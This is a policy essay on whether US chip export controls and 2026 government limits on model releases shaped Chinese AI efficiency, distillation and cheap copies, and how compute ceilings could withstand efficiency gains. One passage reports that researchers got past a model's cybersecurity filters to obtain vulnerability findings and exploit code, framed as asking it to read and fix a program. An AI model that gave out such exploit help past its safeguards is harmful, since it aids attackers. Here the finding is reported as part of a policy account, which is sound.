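DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, a month later. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that cost $5.576 million. This figure excludes all earlier research and trial runs, which many commentators overlooked when they compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

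Josephson compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model whose final training run took 30.84 million hours on the faster H100, about 11 times as many as V3 took on the H800. Most of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that V3 needs about 250 billion operations to train on each token, while the conventional Llama model needs 2,448 billion, or 9.8 times as many. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the rest of DeepSeek's engineering reduced chip hours by a further factor of only about 1.1. On this rough estimate, that engineering made an hour on an H800 about as productive as an hour on an H100.

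The H800 does the arithmetic of AI training as fast as an H100, but the links between the eight chips in a server carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so they sit idle when the links are slow. The table sorts V3's main techniques by whether the limit on link speed prompted them.

| Technique | What it does | Did the slow links prompt it? |
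|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | Avoids splitting a layer's arithmetic among chips, which would have to swap partial results all the time | Yes |
| DualPipe | Schedules computation so that chips keep working while data travels | Partly |
| Limited routing | Sends each token to experts on at most four servers | Partly |
| Mixture of experts | Uses about a twentieth of the parameters for each token | No |
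| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the stored keys and values to 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B | No |
| 8-bit training | Does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, which in theory doubles its speed | No |
| Multi-token prediction | Drafts extra tokens, which makes the finished model write 1.8 times as fast | No |

Zhao and colleagues present DualPipe and the limited routing as adaptations to the H800. Yet both mainly deal with traffic between servers, and the H800's cut affected links inside them. According to the technical report, spreading experts across servers made communication take about as long as computation, so without DualPipe the run might have taken nearly twice as long. A laboratory with H100s and the same network cards would have faced the same delay. Limited routing sends a token once to each server, and the faster internal links pass it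 on. It should work at least as well on H100s, whose internal links are more than twice as fast as the H800's.

Mixture of experts saved by far the most, but the chip restriction explains it least well. Tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts, so this design needs more communication between chips than a conventional one, and slower links make it harder to use. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also traces the design outside China, through Google's GShard in 2020 and Mixtral in January 2024. Mixtral came from Mistral, a French company that the export controls did not restrict.

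The other techniques in the table would appeal to any laboratory. Nvidia's hardware had supported 8-bit training for some time, although Zhao and colleagues say no open large model had used it before V3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that latent attention began when a young researcher who was summarising how attention designs had evolved thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work.

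A shortage of chips can still encourage research unrelated to slow links between chips, because a laboratory with few chips values every saving more. DeepSeek was short of chips in at least one respect. Its network design could have connected 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. The techniques alone can't show whether researchers with eight times as many chips would have tried as hard to save them.

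### The case that scarcity forced invention

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls are directly leading Chinese companies to create training methods that use compute very efficiently. Liang's remarks give this argument some support. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on shipping advanced chips, and that the company studied new model designs to get more ability out of limited resources.

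But Liang gave other reasons in the same interview. He wanted China to contribute original research after decades of following others, and he thought Chinese companies lacked confidence more than capital. He also estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with model design and training accounting for a factor of two and data for another factor of two. So by Liang's account, Chinese laboratories were still less efficient than foreign ones almost two years into the controls. They had been catching up, which they would have wanted to do with or without a ban.

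Gupta, Walker and Reddie argue in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that efficiency gains have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States. They cite Tencent, which powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20 chips that the rules then permitted. But their argument concerns gains across machine learning generally, so it is as much evidence of gains that would have happened anyway as of gains the controls prompted.

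The best causal evidence comes from an older US rule, which in 2007 restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials first listed 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted products with those that had been importing only the dropped ones.

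| Change relative to the comparison firms | Effect |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Domestic suppliers' patents related to the restricted goods | +361% |

These effects are large and grew over time. But officials decided which products to drop partly by whether other countries sold them, which weakens the comparison, since firms that relied on the dropped products may have faced different markets even without the rule. Patent counts also don't measure whether a firm ended up better off than it would have been with the imports.

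The bigger difficulty is applying the result to AI. A machinery firm that loses access to a component can still hire engineers to design a replacement, but AI researchers need the restricted chips to run their experiments. The closest parallel to Liu and colleagues' finding is probably Chinese chip design, where domestic suppliers should respond most strongly to the ban. Restrictions on particular companies have had the opposite effect. When Washington puts a Chinese firm on its Entity List, which limits what American suppliers may sell to it, the firm's patents fall in number and quality.

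Evidence on AI research itself is weaker. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts papers from January 2022 to the end of 2025 on topics such as compression and efficient inference and fine-tuning. China's output of these papers rose relative to America's after the controls began in October 2022. But the study measures the difference in the number of papers, not in the share of each country's research, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general. If Chinese researchers went from 100 efficiency papers in 1,000 to 200 in 2,000 while Americans stayed at 100 in 1,000, the difference would rise by 100 although neither country had changed its emphasis. The data also cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the rise had already begun.

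Jin and colleagues also looked at how often developers copied code projects on GitHub around four US policy events. Copying of language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they class as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they class as American. They inferred the country from the time of day, a crude method that would probably count many Europeans as Chinese. They describe the pattern as an association. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a 2026 conference study, found that gains on AI tests followed successive restrictions on Nvidia chips, but scores were rising everywhere, so the restrictions may not have caused those gains either.

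### The case that V3 was on trend

In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling training costs. He estimated that these costs normally fall about fourfold a year. V3 appeared roughly a year after its American rivals had trained comparable models, and he judged it about a factor of two worse, so it should have cost about an eighth as much to train. Given that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", he thought V3 was on trend at best.

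His conclusion depends on two numbers he did not give exactly, the cost of the American model and the yearly rate. The table shows what V3 should have cost under different assumptions, keeping his factor of two for quality. The actual figure was $5.6 million.

| Normal yearly fall in cost | If the American model cost $30 million | If it cost $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | $8.8 million | $14.7 million |
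| 3-fold | $5.0 million | $8.3 million |
| 4-fold | $3.8 million | $6.3 million |
| 10-fold | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

If training costs fall threefold or fourfold a year, V3 cost between two-thirds and 1.5 times what the trend predicts. It looks like a breakthrough only if costs had been falling 1.7-fold a year, a 2020 estimate by Amodei's former team at OpenAI that counted only algorithmic progress. V3 also followed models that others had already built, and estimates of how fast costs fall for developers who are catching up are well above threefold a year. By those estimates, V3's cost would be unremarkable or even high.

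Amodei has a stake in the debate, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and favours stricter controls, but RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes the same point, noting that leading American companies also constantly improve performance within fixed compute budgets. Amodei credited DeepSeek with real innovations, particularly in handling stored keys and values and in pushing mixture of experts further than before. He attributed them to talented engineers and wrote that the controls were "not the main factor".

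Scarcity may still have had some effect even though DeepSeek stayed on trend. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two to three of those of the largest American companies. A laboratory with a third to a half of its rivals' chips can run fewer experiments and should fall behind, other things being equal. Pressure to economise could be one reason DeepSeek did not fall far behind. Other possible reasons are skill and the advantage of following an approach that another laboratory had already found.

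### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would start with the training compute that Chinese laboratories needed to reach a given score before and after the controls, and compare the change with that elsewhere. Suppose that in 2022 a Chinese laboratory needed 8 × 10^24 FLOP for some score and an American one needed 2 × 10^24, and that two years later both needed 2 × 10^23. The Chinese requirement would have fallen 40-fold and the American one 10-fold, which would suggest that the controls made the Chinese reduction four times larger.

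Crediting export controls with the efficiency gain would be wrong if laboratories that are behind usually catch up, since published methods let them do so without any ban. A better comparison is a laboratory that started equally far behind but could buy whatever chips it wanted. One candidate is Mistral, which Zhao and colleagues name alongside DeepSeek as a start-up trying to build leading models without the technology giants' computing clusters. If Mistral's computing requirement had also fallen 40-fold, the controls would account for none of the gain.

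Smuggling would distort this test by making Chinese laboratories look more efficient than they are. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The United States never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so any H100s DeepSeek had must have arrived illegally or through a company abroad. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek complied fully with the controls. If the report is right, V3's training run used about 4% of the company's chips, and DeepSeek had far more compute for experiments than the run suggests. In November 2026 members of the US Congress were still asking for records of a Singapore case over diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

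Stockpiles distort the test in the other direction, because they delay the limit's effect. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites press reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms. High-Flyer could then buy H800s for another year. Amodei thinks the controls could never have kept a few tens of thousands of chips out of China and were useful only against purchases in the millions. On that view, the limit had hardly affected DeepSeek when it built V3, so the model's efficiency is weak evidence of how a laboratory behaves under a limit that seriously constrains it.

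Chinese laboratories can also train on the answers of American models, which reduces the compute they need with or without chip restrictions. American companies can in turn learn from DeepSeek, which published its methods and much of its code. Amodei expected them to apply any of its innovations they had not already found. The more they did so, the smaller the difference in efficiency between the two countries would look, even if chip scarcity had produced the methods.

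Data on Chinese computing power are also poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10% to 20% of China's total capacity, and Chinese owners had reasons to disclose less after the controls, especially if they were using smuggled chips.

### The gap in late 2026

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, estimates that after four years of controls the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, he estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of its compute advantage.

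The square root also gives a rough idea of how much more progress scarcity would have to draw from each experiment to cancel out the controls. If the controls account for the whole 3.5-fold gap, Chinese researchers would have to get 1.9 times as much progress from the same experiments. If the controls account for a factor of two and smaller budgets explain the rest, they would have to get about 1.4 times as much. The record of V3 is compatible with a gain of that size but does not show one.

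The controls clearly explain a good part of the gap. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a report by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that H200 sales at the maximum the January rule allows would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. That would cut the American lead from Parrack's ratio of nine to one to about 2.6 to one. But China itself held up the H200s, presumably to protect its own chipmakers, so part of the 2026 shortage is Beijing's choice.

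*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that a performance gap created by export controls will last long, given how much countries are investing in AI hardware. That may prove right for the quality of individual chips, but the gap in total computing power has persisted so far.

Liang seems to agree that the shortage hurts. He traced every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power, according to minutes of a July 2026 investor meeting reported in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He blamed lower investment as well as the restrictions on buying chips. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes, and a founder raising money has a reason to say he lacks only money and chips. Still, he would be unlikely to say this if he thought scarcity had been good for his laboratory.

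Chinese models have kept growing despite the chip shortage. DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts don't measure training compute, but these show that Chinese laboratories did not respond to export controls by settling for small models. Other laboratories are also doing more with less compute, as Anthropic's modest training runs in 2026 show.

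The price cuts by Chinese companies also need little explanation specific to China. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, it charged one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and set off a price war in China. Liang said this still left a small profit, so at least part of the low price reflected low costs. But prices were also falling steeply outside China. Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

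The controls changed the direction of Chinese work more visibly than its efficiency. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, DeepSeek worked with Huawei before V4's launch so that the model would run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, and V4 also runs on chips from Cambricon, another Chinese maker. It was the first leading Chinese model that engineers adapted to domestic chips from the start. Reports disagree on how DeepSeek trained it, and several suggest a mix of Nvidia and Huawei hardware. V3 had relied on Nvidia because Chinese chips were scarcer and weaker. Jin and colleagues also see a turn toward open-weight models, which a company can run and adapt without depending on a foreign supplier, though Chinese policy had encouraged open source before the controls began.

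Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that laboratories in rival countries are adapting to hardware limits instead of being held back by them. Parrack's figures suggest that the laboratories are both adapting and being held back. Josephson also expects such controls to slow progress without stopping it, because V3's most valuable techniques work best at large scale, where a shortage of chips matters most. On the evidence so far, the controls slowed Chinese laboratories and redirected some of their research, while any extra efficiency they caused was probably modest compared with the baseline.

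Even a modest extra gain spreads widely when a laboratory publishes it. Laboratories in other countries, and people the controls never targeted, received V3's methods and parameters on the same day as Chinese companies. Zhao and colleagues mention free software that runs all of V3 on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second.

The efficiency gains would also matter more if the export controls failed. Brookings expects China eventually to make its own leading chips and then to have both plentiful compute and efficient methods. American policy could make that happen sooner. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, one of the largest American AI clusters, had in March. DeepSeek could then apply everything it learned while it was short of chips.

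## Do limits on release speed up cheap copies?

A release limit restricts who may use a finished model, whereas chip controls restrict the hardware used to train it. In June 2026, the US government kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models from the public for two to three weeks. Such a limit slows outsiders who want to build a cheap equivalent, because they cannot distil a model that they cannot query. But it also rewards anyone who can offer a comparable model at a low price, because customers who cannot buy the original still want one like it.

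### The June delays

In April 2026, according to The Information, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

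On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter had given no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

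The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports repeating the test on older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. These models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

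On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) noted that the department's letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and computing power for joint research.

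Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. It released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it.

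| Model | Form of the limit | Who had access meanwhile | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export control directive | Nobody | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Export control directive | Nobody until 26 June, then a small group | 12 to 30 June | 18 days, or 14 for that group |
| GPT-5.6 | Government request | About 20 companies | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. A White House official said the government had cleared nothing, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

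### The White House vetting plan

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order asks companies to submit models up to 30 days before release and rules out any compulsory federal licence.

On 4 August officials showed companies the resulting framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. The framework excludes open models, and nothing in it is meant to restrict them once developers have released them.

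CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still secret. Five Democratic senators had already asked what standards officials were using. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

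The government has since kept to voluntary measures. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for the four main goals of a nonbinding accord with the laboratories. Companies must hire outside safety auditors by the end of December.

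The framework can delay the release of a closed model by up to 30 days, but it exempts open models. A company could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, which would spread the model's capabilities most widely. The leading companies are unlikely to give away their best products to avoid a review, but a company with less to lose might.

### A missing teacher

The June delays probably hindered would-be copiers very little. They could query Fable 5 for three days before the directive and again from 1 July. In between, they could still use other strong models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A student model trained on those would have missed only the abilities that Fable 5 had and the other models lacked.

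Fable 5's filters are a more lasting obstacle to copying. When they block a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, so an outsider who asks for help with an attack gets the weaker model's answers. Anthropic can therefore sell access to most of Fable 5's abilities while withholding the answers that would teach a copy the most dangerous ones.

The separation is imperfect because attacking and repairing software require many of the same skills. Anthropic said that the technique reported to the government essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws. A company that sells a model for programming cannot block all such requests, so student models trained on its permitted answers may still become better at finding vulnerabilities.

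### Unmet demand

A release limit can also delay cheap models that the developer has ready. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and the government's request covered all of them. The smallest, Luna, cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for the strongest, Sol. OpenAI said that the middle one, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. For 13 days, most customers could not buy Terra, although GPT-5.5 was already on sale.

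Some buyers turned to open-weight models that summer. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Kong said use of these models had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less and were good enough for many routine tasks. Breached.Company (2026), a security blog, advised businesses to be ready to switch to an open-weight model as a hedge against government policy.

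Price explains this shift better than the delays do, because the shift began before them. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were already Chinese in April. The Asia Society attributes their popularity to low cost and to demand from AI agents, which use many tokens.

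The models that alarmed Washington in July cannot have been a response to the delays either. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 three days later, according to the investor Tunguz. Kimi K3 came out 34 days after the directive against Fable 5. DeepSeek needed 57 days just to train V3, a model about a quarter the size of Kimi K3, so Moonshot had almost certainly started training before June.

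A delay of two or three weeks gives a rival little reason to start a new model, since the original will be back on sale long before the copy is ready. But if customers came to believe that the US government might repeatedly withdraw American models without notice, they would have a lasting reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. Developers of open-weight models could then count on that demand when deciding how much to spend on training.

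### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI published its estimate of a four-month lag in May, so it describes the period before the delays. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly since the previous measurement in October 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index during the suspension of Fable 5. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 to Fable 5's 60.

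Later estimates cover narrower abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's October figure for the same field is based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
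|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Before 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | 17 June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| Semafor, on the UK institute | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

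No source measured the same ability in the same way before and after the delays, so these figures can't be used to compare the lag in the two periods. The later figures are higher, but they come from specialised tests, on which open models may always have been further behind.

Even a matching pair of estimates might mislead, because researchers usually measure the lag from a closed model's release to the date an open model equalled it. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and an open model equals it on 1 July. If the company releases its model immediately, the lag is four months. If a government delays the release until 1 April and the open model still arrives on 1 July, the lag is three months, although nobody has worked any faster. But if the open model's developers needed the closed model to train theirs, they would finish a month later and the lag would stay at four months.

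The June delays were too short for this to matter much. Fable 5 had already come out, so its suspension did not change its release date. GPT-5.6's wider release was 13 days late, which is about a tenth of a four-month lag and too little to show up in estimates that round to whole months. But if the August framework regularly added 30 days to closed releases, the measured lag could fall by up to a quarter even if followers worked no faster.

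### How long the withheld abilities stayed scarce

Older models already had the ability that prompted the June directive, so it was not scarce. Mythos's stronger cyber abilities stayed scarce for longer. Anthropic began sharing the model with partners in April. On 26 June OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a security test, while using about a third as many output tokens. Sol went on general sale on 9 July, so on this test about three months passed between the first limited release and the sale of a comparable model.

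This was only a partial match. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out a whole attack reliably. In tests on web browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete one by itself. Sol also had filters of its own. OpenAI spends as much on computing as anyone in the field, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly a cheap imitator could catch up.

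Epoch AI estimated in October that the open model GLM-5.3 performed at a level closed models had reached between mid-March and mid-April, about when Anthropic began sharing Mythos. Open models may therefore have come close to the first Mythos after about six months, but the estimate is too coarse to show whether they had matched it.

General ability and cyber ability seem to spread at different speeds, and the limits of 2026 were mostly about cyber ability. In May, Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Axios pointed out that Kimi K3 appeared only ten weeks later, which made the gap look shorter than he had said. But in October the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity on Epoch AI's measure, near the bottom of his range.

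### Home-grown and derived ability

Commentators disagree about whether slower American releases help Chinese laboratories. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) warned that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China was speeding up. The AI Futures Project expects slower releases to hinder Chinese laboratories, which would have less to distil or steal. The answer depends largely on how much of these laboratories' ability is their own and how much derives from American models, a distinction drawn in a LessWrong post by tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer (1 December 2026).

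An example with partly invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, and open models trail by about 8 points. Suppose the best closed model scores 160 and the best open one 152. A government then forbids the release of anything above 160 for a year, while the companies continue improving their internal models to 174. The open developers gain 14 points a year as long as they have a stronger model to learn from. After about seven months they reach 160, and from then on they can improve only through their own work because no stronger model has been released.

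| Home-grown share of open developers' progress | Open model's score after a year | Gap to the unreleased frontier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 8 |
| Half | 163 | 11 |
| None | 160 | 14 |

Without the limit, the open model would score 166 whatever share of its progress is home-grown. In this example, the release limit therefore never speeds up the open developers by itself, and it slows them if they depend on American models. It backfires only if unmet demand brings them enough extra money and effort to outweigh the loss of those models as teachers. If half their progress is home-grown, they would have to double their home-grown pace in the last five months to reach 166. If all of it is home-grown, any extra effort prompted by the limit would speed up cheap copies.

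In the first two rows, it takes seven months for open models to overtake the best model that American companies are allowed to sell. To customers, that would look like China catching up, although the open developers would be no further ahead than without the limit.

The example also shows that the AI Futures Project's argument applies only partly to release limits. A release limit prevents followers from distilling stronger models, but companies still build those models internally, so there would be as much to steal as before. The project's own proposals would slow development itself, which would reduce both what followers could distil and what thieves could steal.

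The evidence is mixed on how much of Chinese laboratories' progress is their own. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lag of only a few months is hard to explain without some outside help, which could come from distillation, published research, leaked methods or the usual advantage of following. The Asia Society reports that the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers has shrunk from 12–14 months to about 2–3 months, and takes this as evidence against relying on chip controls. But copying American models could also narrow the gap.

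Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, argues that Chinese laboratories rely too much on distillation, which limits how capable their models can become. It thinks their chip shortage makes this worse by slowing their experiments. It also thinks the American lead in coding agents is large and does not appear to be closing. If so, a long limit on releases would hurt Chinese laboratories more than one would guess from the price war.

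### The dispute over distillation

American companies have tried to stop rivals from distilling their models without permission. Success would affect copiers in much the same way as a release limit, without restricting ordinary customers. Martindale (2026) reported in September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that the companies had complained to the authorities. They fear that foreign competitors are using their models' output to train cheaper and faster alternatives. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

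Buying the text to distil a model is cheap compared with training one. The 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for distilling DeepSeek-R1 would cost $120,000 from GPT-5.6 Sol or $24,000 from Luna. Distilling long agent tasks would need far more text than distilling R1's answers, but even a hundred times as much from Sol would cost $12 million, or less with a discount. Price alone will not deter a well-funded laboratory, so a company that wants to prevent copying has to refuse the customer.

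The economic case for restricting distillation is that whoever copies a model avoids most of the cost of developing it. If every new model soon has a cheap imitation, the companies that develop frontier models earn less from them. The safety case is that a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards. A government that has just spent weeks checking the filters on Fable 5 has reason to object if an unfiltered model learns the same skills from Fable 5's answers.

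Enforcement is the weak point. Martindale thinks companies may be able to stop direct attempts to copy their models fairly simply, but conversations bought from third parties are much harder to control. Tighter checks on customers would also inconvenience legitimate users. The June directive was aimed at foreign users, but it cut off everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them from American ones.

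Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* objects to the ban itself. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and start-ups like those it backs benefit from cheap models. It argues that Western businesses already get some abilities developed in the West through Chinese models, and then depend on those models. It also points out that the leading laboratories trained their own models on the open web. Sequoia would allow distillation on agreed terms that set who qualifies, the price, how long copies must lag behind the original and which abilities remain off limits.

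Such a licence would give away little if the delay were about as long as the existing lag. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a company that could legally distil a general-purpose model four months after release would produce something close to what open-weight developers already offer by then. Cybersecurity would need a longer delay or an exclusion, because the lag there is longer and the harm is greater. A licence would not stop laboratories from copying without one, but fewer Western companies would have a reason to buy the unlicensed copies.

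A strict ban could also push Chinese laboratories toward research they now neglect. If Gradient Flow is right, distillation has let them put off building their own data pipelines. Losing it would slow them at first, but it would also give them more reason to develop their own data and training methods, much as the chip controls encouraged work on domestic hardware. Any resulting progress would not depend on what American companies chose to release.

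## Can a ceiling be designed to withstand efficiency gains?

A ban on distillation would close one cheap route to a strong model and increase the incentive to find another. Any ceiling creates this incentive to some degree. A regulator can respond by tightening the limit as methods improve, limiting capability instead of compute, applying the limit to the methods developers use to get around it, or restricting the research that produces those methods. A government can also accept that the ceiling will become less effective over time and prepare for that.

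### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The simplest way to offset better algorithms is to lower the compute ceiling as fast as they improve. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP has to fall by about 9% a month, halving every seven and a half months.

Such a limit eventually applies to small machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues calculate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations at a realistic speed. The table extends their figure to a falling limit, assuming that a gaming card is a tenth as fast as one H100 and ignoring limits on memory.

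| Years after the start | Limit (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the limit | Time for one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years | 32,000 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22 years | 3,500 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 400 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 100 days | 44 years |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 11 days | 5 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^21 | About a day | 6 to 7 months |

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the last row of the table would be reached before the end of year five. Faster chips would shorten that time further. But some gains appear only in very large runs, so small machines could take much longer to get there than the table suggests.

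A compute limit that falls exactly as fast as efficiency improves holds AI capability at its initial level, so customers and scientists go without better models for as long as the limit lasts. Enforcement also gets more expensive, because inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

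The main objection to lowering a limit over time is that nobody knows how fast it should fall. Suppose a regulator cuts a compute limit threefold a year while efficiency improves tenfold. After three years, a developer who obeys the limit can have 37 times the effective compute that the regulator meant to allow. If efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, the limit ends up 6.6 times tighter than intended. Published estimates of the yearly gain include both 1.6-fold and tenfold.

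A regulator can avoid guessing future efficiency gains by tying the limit to performance. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The draft covered any model that used enough compute to perform about as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute threshold in such a rule falls automatically as methods improve, whether or not the rule caused the improvement. The final bill went back to a fixed number of operations.

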